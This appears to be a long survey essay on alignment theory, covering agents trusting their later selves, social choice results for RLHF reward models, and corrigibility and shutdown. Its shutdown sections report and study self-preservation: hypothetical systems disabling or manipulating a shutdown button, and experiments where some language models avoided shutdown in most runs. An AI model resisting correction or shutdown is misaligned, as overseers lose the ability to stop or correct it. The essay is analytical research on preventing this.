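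An agent that works out each choice only when it arises is more realistic, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it presses a red or green button twice without remembering the first press, and wins $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing for a mixture. If it expects its other self to press red, it presses red too. To prove that this kind of agent doesn't strictly prefer to modify itself, Demski and colleagues make five assumptions:

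- A modification that forces a later choice is worth exactly as much as making that choice without the modification.
- Each modification changes only one choice and can't force further modifications.
- Problems like the one with the buttons don't arise.
- The agent knows what rule it will use to make its later choices, though not what it will choose.
- When it thinks about "whatever option turns out to be best", it values this at least as highly as the best specific option.

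Given these assumptions, forcing a later choice can't be worth more than leaving it open, because the agent expects its later self to choose at least as well. Unlike an agent with a reflective oracle, this one trusts its later self without foreseeing what that self will do.

The last assumption is very strong. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. *Communication & Trust*, which Demski wrote later in 2025, relaxes the treatment of self-modification. Every action now has some chance of disrupting the agent's later reasoning, replacing the special actions that rewrote the agent with certainty. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* proposes a weaker form of the chess assumption, in which the agent may undervalue its later choice as long as the average error disappears as it learns.

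Even with weaker assumptions, theorems like these would leave two safety problems. An agent that doesn't strictly prefer to change itself may still be indifferent, and could then change itself by accident or on a whim. The theorems also use the agent's own utility function as the only standard, so an agent with harmful goals would have just as much reason to preserve them.

### Gaps that remain

An obvious next step is to combine logical induction with updateless decision theory, to get an agent that can trust itself without unlimited computing power. The two are hard to combine because an updateless agent acts on its earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything. The agent therefore has to decide which later discoveries to take into account. In the coin example, suppose the coin is biased and the agent sees some practice tosses first. If the predictor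 considers only what the agent would do after seeing those particular tosses, the agent should use them, and pay if the chance of heads is below 10/11. If the predictor averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore the ones it saw. Demski and colleagues want an agent to treat the results of its own calculations in the same way, but they don't yet know how to define an "observation" when the agent has only been thinking.

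An updateless agent would also need a price for the sentence describing its own complete state of belief, which a logical inductor lacks. On any given day, the inductor has prices for finitely many sentences, and a sentence listing all those prices is longer than any sentence it has priced. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a way to extend the prices to such long sentences, and Demski and colleagues conjecture that this and a few further conditions will allow a better theorem.

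The problem of traps is also unsolved. The worst-case rule doesn't help the agent choose between the two locked doors, because each door is worth nothing in its worst case. Tossing a coin guarantees half the best possible reward on average, but regret still grows throughout the agent's lifetime. A theory that covers irreversible mistakes will probably have to use a different standard of success, or assume that the agent gets some warning from people who know where the traps are.

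The results on trust also mostly concern whether an agent can trust its later self, while alignment requires knowing when people can trust a system unlike themselves. *Abram Demski*, a profile on the website of the research training programme MATS, describes a plan to study when one logical inductor should trust another. The first would represent human scientific and philosophical progress, and the second would represent the progress of AI.

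## Setting conditions for combining many people's values

A chatbot serves many people who disagree about what a good answer is. Developers usually train it using a single score for each answer, so they have to combine conflicting judgements into one ranking. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups can combine preferences, addresses the same problem in elections. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys what the theory implies for AI.

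### Arrow's theorem

Majority voting is the obvious method, but it can fail to produce a ranking at all. Suppose three people rank three answers to the same question:

| Person | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | A | B | C |
| Ben | B | C | A |
| Cat | C | A | B |

Suppose three people rank options A, B and C. Two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each person's preferences are consistent, but the majority preferences form what social choice theorists call a Condorcet cycle. No set of scores for the options can match all three majority preferences.

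Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that other voting rules can't escape this kind of trouble for free. With at least three options and a finite number of voters (at least two), no rule meets all of these conditions:

- **Unrestricted domain:** The rule gives a result whatever rankings the voters have.
- **Ordering:** The result is a complete and transitive ranking, possibly with ties.
- **Pareto optimality:** If everyone ranks one option above another, so does the result.
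- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** The result's ranking of two options depends only on how each voter ranks those two.
- **No dictator:** There is no single voter whose strict preferences the result always follows.

The proof also relies on the cycle. A group is decisive if the result always ranks one option above another when all the group's members do. By Pareto optimality, the group of all voters is decisive. Any decisive group of two or more people can be split into two parts. Suppose the first part votes like Ann, the second like Ben, and everyone outside the group like Cat. The whole group prefers B to C, so the result ranks B above C. If the result also ranks A above C, it agrees with the first part against everyone else, because only the first part prefers A to C. Otherwise C is at least as high as A, so B is above A, which only the second part prefers. Either way, the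 result follows one part against everyone else on one pair of options. A further argument from independence and Pareto optimality shows that this part is decisive for every pair. We can therefore keep shrinking the decisive group until it contains one person, the dictator.

The theorem means that any method of combining rankings gives up at least one of the five conditions. This doesn't necessarily mean that AI developers can't take democratic input at all. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, call a similar reading naive, because the conditions worth having depend on the decision. It still helps to know which condition current methods give up.

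### How a reward model counts votes

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, people compare pairs of responses to a prompt and pick the better one. Developers fit a reward model to these choices, then train the chatbot to produce responses with high rewards without straying too far from its original behaviour. The usual reward model assumes that response $y$ beats response $y'$ with probability

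$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))}}$$

where $r$ is the reward. This is the Bradley–Terry model, and training chooses the rewards that make the observed choices most probable. The model treats disagreement as noise around one shared opinion. If people really do want different things, the fitted reward belongs to nobody in particular.

Fitting rewards to comparisons does correspond to a known voting rule, however. The Borda score of a response is the share of comparisons it would win against a randomly chosen alternative. If there is unlimited data and every response can have any reward, the fitted rewards rank responses exactly by their Borda scores. Halpern and colleagues prove this by noting that, at the best fit, a tiny change to one response's reward can't improve the fit. This holds only if the model's average predicted win rate for that response equals its actual win rate. The predicted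 rate rises with the reward, so a response that wins more often must have a higher reward.

For example, suppose three people rank A above B above C, and two rank B above C above A. Fitting the model to all their comparisons gives these rewards, with C's set to 0:

| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.24 |
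| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 1.55 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0 |

The reward model ranks B first, although most people consider A the best response. It predicts that B will beat A 58% of the time, but B actually wins only 40% of the time. Borda scores favour responses that few people dislike, which may suit a chatbot whose users differ widely. Critics object that the rule rewards bland responses.

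Borda violates independence. If we remove C, A beats B by three votes to two, so the ranking of A and B depends on whether C is in the data. This matters more for language models than for elections, because language models produce huge numbers of paraphrases. C could be a slightly clumsier paraphrase of B, so the fitted reward may depend on how many versions of each answer the developers happened to sample. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang proposed giving less weight to responses that have many close neighbours. They proved that adding a near-copy then changes the rewards very little, though someone still has to decide how to measure closeness.

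Developers can also change the voting rule without meaning to. Many reduce each comparison to the majority's choice before training. With enough freedom in the rewards, this produces the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win and would put A first. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) presents training losses that correspond to different voting rules, so that developers can choose a rule deliberately.

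### When training overrules everyone

A real reward model has to score responses that nobody has compared, so it can't give every response an arbitrary reward. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies a simple version of this restriction, called linear social choice. Each response is a list of numbers $x$ describing its features, and its reward is a weighted sum of them, $r(x) = \theta \cdot x$. Each voter has their own list of weights, which determines how they rank the responses. Developers build some reward models in roughly this way, by attaching one linear layer to the features that a language model has already learned.

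The restriction rules out most rankings. If three responses have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2, a linear reward can rank them only in that order or its reverse, so it cannot produce four of the six possible rankings.

Ge and colleagues test training methods against two conditions, Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency. The second requires a method to return the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if such a ranking exists and a linear reward can produce it. Borda scores satisfy the first condition but violate the second, as the example with five people shows. Ge and colleagues prove that standard training with linear rewards can violate both. Their result covers every training loss in a broad family that includes the Bradley–Terry loss, and it holds even when the developers know each voter's complete ranking.

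Training only on the majority's choices restores majority consistency but not Pareto optimality. No linear method that uses only the direction of each majority can guarantee Pareto optimality, whereas in ordinary elections every standard voting rule does.

Ge and colleagues also found a method that meets both conditions. It fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it considers the remaining responses, starting with the one that wins the most majority contests. It takes the first one that some linear reward could put there while keeping the places already filled and respecting every unanimous preference. The method can always finish, because each voter's ranking is assumed to come from a linear reward and respects everything the voters agree on. It also puts a response first whenever most voters do. But if people's rankings don't come from linear rewards over the chosen features, there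 may be no linear ranking that respects all their unanimous preferences.

*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) drops that assumption. It allows a correction to each response's linear reward and finds the smallest total correction that satisfies the conditions, leaving out some majority preferences if there is a cycle. Developers can't compute these corrections for new responses, so a second method also penalises the linear part for each comparison it gets wrong. On a dataset of real people's preferences, the linear reward from this method violated 16.12% fewer of the unanimous and majority preferences than the one from standard training, but most of the violations remained.

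### An example with one voter

A method that tries to fit everyone's choices can still contradict a unanimous preference. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, show how this happens with a single voter. Suppose the voter's weights are (0.5, 1) and the three responses are a = (1, 0), b = (0, 0) and c = (−0.1, 0.1). The voter values a at 0.5, c at 0.05 and b at 0, and so prefers a to c and c to b.

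We now fit a linear reward to these three comparisons, with the restriction that $\theta$ has length 1. The loss for each comparison is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the preferred response's reward minus the other's. The best fit is about $\theta$ = (0.998, 0.055):

| Comparison | Margin, voter's direction | Loss | Margin, best fit | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 0.45 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
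| a over c | 0.40 | 0.51 | 1.09 | 0.29 |
| c over b | 0.04 | 0.67 | −0.09 | 0.74 |
| Total | | 1.68 | | 1.34 |

The best fit gives c a reward of −0.09 and b a reward of 0, so it ranks b above c, although the only voter prefers c. Because b and c are so close together, ranking them wrongly adds just 0.07 to the loss. Turning $\theta$ towards a lowers the loss on the other two comparisons by 0.40, even though the voter's own direction already ranked them correctly. This happens because the loss depends on confidence as well as correctness, and here greater confidence in two correct rankings lowers it by more than the wrong ranking raises it.

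Without the restriction on the length of $\theta$, the problem would disappear, because we could make all three losses tiny by multiplying the voter's weights by a large number. But when several voters disagree, a longer $\theta$ makes the model more confident in wrong predictions about at least one of them. Their disagreement keeps $\theta$ short, so the same trade-off can appear without an explicit limit.

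### Richer models, written principles and better data

Both conditions can still fail with a more flexible reward model. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for polynomials of any fixed degree, and they prove that Pareto optimality can fail for small neural networks with one hidden layer, any fixed width of at least two, and suitably bounded weights. They expect the same of deeper networks and transformers but haven't proved it. In each case they fix the size of the model first and then choose responses on which it fails. A polynomial of higher degree could fit those responses, but it would fail on a different set. The theorems therefore show that no fixed size is safe for all data, but they don't show that violations are common.

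Pareto optimality constrains the reward only when all voters agree, which is rare among thousands of people. But Hollender and Kraiczy argue that the voters needn't be people. In methods such as Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a written list of principles guides the comparisons, and we can treat each principle as a voter. Unanimity is much more likely with only three principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. A violation would then give a response a higher reward than another that is more helpful, more honest and less harmful, which is hard to defend.

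Changing the data works better than enlarging the model, at least in theory. A comparison between two responses has a direction and a length in the space of features. If the comparisons cover all directions evenly and have equal lengths, a linear reward trained in the standard way is Pareto optimal, provided at least two voters differ. This holds even for pairs of responses that aren't in the data. Pareto optimality can fail if the directions are even but the lengths vary.

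In the example with one voter, rescaling all three differences to length 1 turns the best $\theta$ from about 3 degrees above the horizontal axis to just over 45 degrees, which is barely enough to put c above b. Rescaling is easy, but covering directions evenly is harder because developers may have to reweight their comparisons or collect new ones, and features learned by a language model can have thousands of dimensions.

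Majority consistency can fail even with this ideal data, but Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that it should hold. If 51% of voters want one direction and 49% another, the condition requires the reward to follow the 51% completely, and to switch fully to the other direction if a few people change their minds. A compromise often seems more sensible.

### Finer distinctions and more cycles

The choice of features also affects which disagreements a reward model can detect. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, split a reward model's excess loss into embedding loss and agreement cost. Embedding loss comes from treating different responses as the same. Agreement cost comes from preferences that no single score can fit, such as cycles.

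Their example is a cycle like Ann, Ben and Cat's, in which each response beats the next 2/3 of the time. If the features don't distinguish the first response from the third, the model must give both the same reward and predict a tie, although the third wins 2/3 of the time. If the features distinguish all three, no information is missing, but the rewards still can't fit the win rates. The differences in reward must add up to zero around the cycle, while fitting the three win rates would require them to add up to 3 log 2, or about 2.08.

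Dong and colleagues prove lower bounds on the embedding loss and the agreement cost that move in opposite directions as features become finer. In experiments with joke ratings, sushi rankings and comparisons of chatbot dialogues, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as they added dimensions. The total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions.

I think this last result needs care, because a model with finer features can always give the same scores as one with coarser features. If nothing else limits its rewards and training finds the best ones, its total loss can't be higher. In the three-response example, the best total is the same with coarse and fine features, and only the label on the loss changes. If an intermediate level of detail does best, the cause must therefore be imperfect fitting, limited data or restrictions on the rewards (the lower bound does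 restrict them). It is safer to conclude that better features can't remove a cycle.

### How much welfare comparisons can lose

A method can meet conditions on rankings and still serve people badly, because rankings don't show how much anyone cares. Suppose 30% of users value response X at 1 and Y at 0, while the other 70% value Y at 0.2 and X at 0. The average utility of X is 0.30, more than twice Y's 0.14. Suppose also that each user picks X over Y with probability

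$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(u(X)-u(Y))}}$$

with $\beta = 5$. Those who love X nearly always choose it, and the others choose Y 73% of the time. Y then wins 51% of comparisons. The same figures could come from users who are all nearly indifferent, so nobody can tell from the comparisons alone that choosing Y is a serious mistake.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this kind of loss. The distortion of a method is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case over all populations. Choosing Y in the example gives a ratio of 2.14. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

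$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

which is 2.53 when $\beta = 5$. For large $\beta$, and with unlimited data, the results are roughly as follows:

| Method | Free choice of responses | Chatbot must stay close to its original behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Between $\beta$ and a multiple of $\beta^2$ | Can grow exponentially with $\beta$, or without limit |
| Nash learning | $\beta/2$ | $\beta/2$ |

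Nash learning from human feedback doesn't use a reward. It treats training as a game between two chatbots, each trying to give the response that people would prefer to the other's, and looks for a strategy that no opponent can beat more than half the time. If one response beats every other, the chatbot always gives it. If Ann, Ben and Cat are the voters, it gives each of their three answers a third of the time. This avoids breaking the cycle arbitrarily, and Arrow's theorem doesn't rule it out because the result is a lottery, not a ranking. But in the example with X and Y, Nash learning still chooses Y.

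Majority consistency also conflicts with low distortion in this example, because any method that follows the majority must choose Y, the response with less than half the average utility. People who care about total benefit should want to violate majority consistency here. But measuring distortion assumes that we can put everyone's utilities on one scale from 0 to 1 and add them up. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't justify this, because it leaves each person's zero and unit arbitrary.

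Collecting more information would help more than refining the voting rule. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under some conditions, two comparisons per person can reveal how voter types are distributed in the population. Developers could then pursue aims other than the highest average. For example, a response worth 2 to everyone has the same average as one worth 3 to half of people and 1 to the rest, but someone who cares about equality would choose the first.

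Another option is to stop giving everyone the same answers. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, use information about a chatbot's users to match the best possible distortion within every group in a given list, even if the groups overlap. If a group's members share a favourite response, the loss can almost disappear. In tests with people's ratings of coffee and with ratings generated by a language model, distortion fell in every group. Coffee is an easy case, though, because one person's choice doesn't affect anyone else. Answers to dangerous requests can affect other people, so giving each user their own version of a chatbot can't settle whether it should help with them.

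Finally, distortion can grow with the number of options, which is a problem when the options are all possible responses. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) gives limits on distortion that depend on the number of features instead, so adding duplicate responses doesn't weaken them.

### Which conditions suit an AI system

Conditions written for elections don't automatically suit reward models. An election has a fixed list of candidates, and voters usually rank all of them. The people who train a reward model see only a tiny sample of possible responses, and the model has to score the rest. Dai and Fleisig therefore restate unanimity so that it covers unseen responses and voters and requires a clear difference in reward when everyone has a clear preference. They consider some other conditions irrelevant, such as that a voting rule never produce a tie.

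They also think that strategic voting is less of a concern when there are so many alternatives. Others take it more seriously. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies methods under which nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences, mainly random dictatorship, in which a randomly chosen person's preferences decide the outcome. This rule can give strange results if that person has unusual views.

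Pareto optimality has the strongest case of the conditions in this section, particularly when the voters are principles. Resistance to near-copies also seems essential, since the number of paraphrases in a dataset shouldn't determine what a chatbot values. Majority consistency has a much weaker case because it ignores both the size of the majority and how much the minority cares.

### Who counts as a voter

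All these theorems take the list of voters as given. In practice, the voters are the people developers hired to compare responses, and Dai and Fleisig note that they may not represent the wider population. A method could satisfy every condition for these voters and still ignore everyone else.

In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues that we should always ask for whom a system is aligned. This could include people who never use the system, as well as its developers and users. For example, police forces may buy software that predicts crime, but the residents of heavily policed areas bear the consequences of its errors and have the least power to correct it. LaCroix concludes that alignment is mainly a problem of governance, which institutions have to manage continually. This seems right about the choice of voters, which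 no theorem can make for us. The theorems are still useful, though, because an institution that has chosen its voters needs a way to combine their views.

Treating principles as voters leaves open how to combine people's values, because the people who write the principles and decide how much weight each one gets may disagree too.

### Whether preferences are the right thing to combine

A more radical objection is that developers shouldn't aggregate preferences at all. Dai and Fleisig point out that people comparing responses tend to favour flattery and length. If every voter prefers a flattering falsehood to an unwelcome truth, Pareto optimality requires the reward model to score the falsehood higher.

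*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan and co-authors, which Halpern and colleagues include in their survey, argues that preferences represent values poorly and may leave some values incomparable. It proposes aligning an AI system with standards suited to its role, as we expect a doctor to follow medical ethics and not just patients' wishes. The people affected would negotiate those standards.

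This answers the problem of flattery, because a standard of honesty can take priority over what voters like. But a role usually has several standards, and they conflict. Suppose a developer ranks three answers by honesty, by kindness and by brevity, and the three rankings match those of Ann, Ben and Cat. Combining them into one overall ranking leads to the same cycle, and Arrow's theorem applies to standards as it does to people. The developer can avoid this by comparing how much each standard matters in the case at hand, which requires more information than a ranking contains.

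## Setting conditions for accepting correction and shutdown

Developers who combine people's values carefully can still get them wrong, and may find out only when a system is running. They will then want to change it or switch it off. As Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) explain in *Corrigibility*, a system that maximises a utility function usually has a reason to resist, because it will score higher on that function if it keeps running with the same goal, even if it knows its programmers meant to give it a different one.

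### What corrigibility requires

Soares and colleagues call a system corrigible if it tolerates or assists many kinds of correction. At a minimum, it must let its programmers alter it or turn it off, and must not deceive or manipulate them. It should also tend to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them. It must remain correctable as it changes itself or builds other systems.

They study a small part of this problem, a system with a shutdown button. Its programmers have a utility function for ordinary work, $U_N$, which may be flawed, and another, $U_S$, that rewards shutting down safely. They want to combine these into one function that meets five desiderata:

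1. The system shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to stop people from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or get someone else to.
4. It builds other systems only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it maximises $U_N$.

Penalizing a system for deceiving people or blocking the shutdown button doesn't remove its motive for doing either, so it would still have a reason to look for ways to influence people that the penalties don't cover. Soares and colleagues compare such penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element.

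Making the system uncertain about its goal isn't enough either. Suppose programmers tell it to maximise people's inner satisfaction, and expect to correct any mistakes by expressing dissatisfaction. The system might willingly learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people by switching it off.

### Utility indifference

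Suppose a robot expects 10 units of utility from its work if it keeps running, there is a 50% chance that someone will press its shutdown button, and disabling the button reduces its utility by 1. If shutting down is worth 3, leaving the button alone is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 3 = 6.5 and disabling it is worth 10 − 1 = 9, so the robot disables it. If shutting down is worth 20, the robot has an incentive to get someone to press the button, and may do harm to make that happen. If shutting down is also worth 10, the robot has neither incentive.

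Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, proposed an approach of this kind, using the example of a person who sits with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI system if it turns against people. Soares and colleagues study a version that keeps the two cases balanced whatever the system does. If $a$ is the system's action before it learns whether anyone has pressed the button, then

$$U = \begin{cases} U_N & \text{if nobody presses the button} \\ U_S + f(a) & \text{if someone presses it} \end{cases}$$

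$$f(a) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press}; a] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press}; a]$$

The correction $f(a)$ doesn't depend on anything the system does after the button is pressed, so after a press the system follows $U_S$ and shuts down. Before then, its expected utility is the same whether or not the button is pressed, so it won't give up any utility to make a press more or less likely.

However, the system also won't give up any value to ensure that the machines it builds can be shut down. Suppose it is choosing between two versions of software for heavy machinery. One ignores the shutdown button and is worth 10 if nobody presses it and −100 if someone does. The other obeys the button and is worth 9.99 if nobody presses it and 0 if someone does. The correction makes up for any loss from a button press, so the system values the two versions at 10 and 9.99 and chooses the one that ignores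 the button.

The system also behaves as if nobody will ever press the button, which gives it a reason to press the button itself. Suppose it will get 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the coin is worth 5. If the system builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads. The system counts only those cases, so it values this plan at 10 and builds the arm. If it couldn't reach the button, it might instead commit to doing damage after any bad news, so that people would press the button for it.

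Soares and colleagues think a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might solve the problem with the arm. The problem with the machinery seems harder, because the compensation that causes it is central to the method. The desiderata also conflict here, since it is unclear how much ordinary work a system should give up to keep its machines stoppable. $U_S$ is hard to write too. For example, a system halfway through constructing a building could endanger people nearby if it stopped all its machines at once.

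### The off-switch game

In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead gave the system an incentive to seek a person's judgement. In their off-switch game, the system and the person share a utility function, but only the person knows what it is. The system can act, switch itself off, or defer to the person, who then lets it act or switches it off.

Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and switching off is worth 0. A well-informed person would allow the action only when it is good, so deferring to them has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6. If the person makes the wrong choice a quarter of the time, that falls to 0.6 × 0.75 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.25 × 20 = 2.5.

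| The system's belief | Act | Switch off | Defer to a well-informed person | Defer to a person who errs a quarter of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% chance of +10, 40% chance of −20 | −2 | 0 | 6 | 2.5 |
| Certain of +10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 7.5 |

A system that is certain the payoff is +10 therefore does better by acting than by deferring to the person who makes mistakes. With these payoffs, it will defer only if it thinks the chance of a good result is between 40% and about 86%. Deferring only in that range is sensible if the system's confidence is justified. But people most need an off switch when a system is confident and wrong, and such a system has no reason to defer in this game.

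*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* extends the game to systems that learn a person's utilities from their choices. It proves that when the person sometimes makes mistakes, the system will remain under supervision only if it represents its uncertainty about those utilities. A reward model that gives a single best guess doesn't represent this uncertainty.

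People with incomplete preferences may find two options incomparable and, if they have to choose, may choose differently on different days. A system that assumes complete preferences will interpret this as error, and so will have less reason to defer to them. The paper concludes that the system has to allow for incomparable options.

### Thornley's theorems

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves results that apply even to systems that don't maximise expected utility. In the basic setting, a system can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent someone from pressing it, or try to cause someone to press it. Its choice affects only the probability of a press. Thornley makes six assumptions:

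- The system's preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on what other options it has.
- It predicts what it would do at the next step and uses these predictions to evaluate its present actions.
- It doesn't care in itself whether it has tried to manipulate the button.
- If it is indifferent between two options, it doesn't mind how a lottery divides probability between them.
- Its preferences are transitive.
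- It prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a larger chance of X, with Y otherwise, to a smaller one.

Under these assumptions, a system that prefers to keep running will reliably try to prevent a press, and one that prefers to shut down will reliably try to cause one. The main step of the proof is that preventing a press moves probability from shutting down to continuing to run. By the last assumption, a system that prefers to keep running must prefer this shift.

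A system could avoid both kinds of behaviour by having no preference about the button, but Thornley shows that this is difficult for a useful system. Suppose such a system discovers between 0 and 5 facts in either a short run or a long run, and prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the system's preferences are complete and transitive, it can lack a preference in at most 6 of these pairs. For example, if it is indifferent between 3 facts in a short run and 2 in a long run, it must prefer 4 facts in a short run to 2 in a long one.

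A patient system will spend time and effort to manipulate the button. Suppose it would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, but will discover none tomorrow if it is shut down tonight. It will then give up today's 50 facts to avoid the shutdown. Thornley proves a general version of this result for systems with complete and transitive preferences that care only about how much they achieve at each step and when someone presses the button. A more patient system will sacrifice more, but making a system less patient also makes it less useful.

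To be sure that a system will not manipulate the button, its designers must ensure that it violates at least one of the assumptions. Training it to dislike manipulating the button might not be enough, because it might learn to avoid only the methods it was trained against, and then build a decoy button or make misleading arguments. The dislike might also be too weak to stop the system when it has an unusually large amount to gain. Thornley says that nobody understands AI systems well enough to rule out either possibility.

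### Preferences only between histories of equal length

Thornley proposes dropping completeness. The system would have preferences between histories in which it shuts down at the same time, but a preferential gap between any two histories of different lengths. It would still prefer 5 facts to 4 in a short run, but would have no preference between either of these and any long run. Under some further conditions, Thornley proves that such a system is neutral, meaning that it never gives anything up to shift probability between different lengths.

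One test question shows what neutrality requires. An AI system is writing a speech. It has a 60% chance of shutting down early, which would give it a score of 4, and a 40% chance of shutting down late, which would give it a score of 9. It can spend time changing these chances to 30% and 70%, but the scores would fall to 3 and 8. Its expected score would rise from 6 to 6.5, so a system that maximised its expected score would do this. A neutral system would refuse, because its score would be lower whether it shut down early or late.

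In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) trained simple agents to behave this way in small grid worlds, where they collected coins and could press a button to delay shutdown. Each agent's reward depended on how many coins it collected relative to the most it could have collected in a run of the same length, and the reward was lower if the agent kept choosing the same length. Agents therefore learn to vary the length at random and to collect as many coins as they can within each run.

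Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, applied the method to neural networks in grid worlds and to two language models with about 8 billion parameters each. In new grid worlds, the networks collected about 74% of the coins available for the run length they chose, compared with 64–67% for networks trained in the ordinary way. They also mixed short and long runs, while the ordinarily trained networks always chose the same length.

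The language models learned from 2,048 written scenarios in which they chose between better and worse results in short and long runs. Cullen and colleagues then tested them on new scenarios, including 500 like the one about the speech:

| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of choosing a longer run | 99.5% | 48.7% | 78.9% | 50.2% |
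| Average probability of paying to delay shutdown | 62.0% | 29.7% | 41.8% | 22.7% |
| Scenarios where paying is the likeliest choice | 59.4% | 0.6% | 53.0% | 0.0% |

The training clearly affected a kind of choice that the models hadn't practised. But they still gave paying an average probability of 23–30%, whereas a neutral system would never pay. Cullen and colleagues also ran a follow-up test where delaying shutdown brought little benefit. The share of scenarios where paying was the most likely choice was 17 to 27 percentage points lower with the method than with ordinary fine-tuning, a smaller effect than in the table. The models only had to pick an option from a list, so these experiments can't show how a more capable system would behave if it could prevent its own shutdown.

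### Whether systems would resist a request

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, accepts Thornley's proofs but argues that they don't show it is hard to shut down a system before it causes a catastrophe. One reason is that the proofs leave out how the system responds to a request to shut down. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. Similarly, a system may prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop. The request is evidence that continuing would be harmful, and a system that cares about people's wishes may also dislike ignoring them.

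Thornley could reply that people need an off switch most when a system doesn't care about their wishes. Thorstad answers that this is a further assumption, and that imperfect alignment alone would not make a system ignore an urgent warning about a catastrophe. This seems a fair criticism of using the theorems to predict disaster. It helps designers who want a guarantee less, because they would have to know that the system cares enough about people's wishes.

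Thorstad also examines a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar. They assume that a trained system is equally likely to have learned any goal that leads to the best behaviour in training. In some new situations, most of these goals favour avoiding shutdown, because a system that keeps running has many more possible futures. Thorstad objects that training also affects behaviour in new situations. For example, a system that has learned not to steal garden snakes probably won't steal an albino one, even if it has never encountered one before.

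The experimental evidence is mixed. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 language models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown and kept working in 88–95% of runs. When the prompt told them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the prompt also said that this instruction took priority over every other.

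Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining more clearly how to comply or why the shutdown was happening. Thorstad concludes that unclear instructions may account for much of it, and points out that nothing harmful would have happened if the models had kept working. But "Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty" notes another result from Schlatter and colleagues that is harder to dismiss. Most models resisted more when the instruction was in the system prompt, which is supposed to take precedence over user messages.

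Thorstad's other main criticism is that Thornley's proposal makes systems less useful. Suppose an agent can collect a coin worth 2 in a short run, or press a button for a longer run and collect one worth 4. An ordinary agent gets 4, but a neutral agent, which chooses the length at random, gets 3 on average. If the second coin were worth 1,000, the neutral agent would still miss it half the time. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness doesn't count this loss, because it scores agents only against others that run for the same length of time. They suggest that, during training, companies give agents clear ways to affect how long they run. They hope that the agents will then be useful where they can't affect run length, and both useful and neutral once deployed. But a deployed system might still decline to spend effort on useful ways of staying in operation, such as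 recharging its battery.

### Giving shutdown absolute priority

"Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty" instead proposes ranking shutdown instructions above everything else. Suppose a system adds its utility for obeying such an instruction to its utility for the task. If obeying is worth 50, the system will disobey whenever finishing the task is worth more than 50, and raising the figure to 5,000 only raises that threshold. The value of shutting down must also depend on what the person has said, or the system will always try to shut down.

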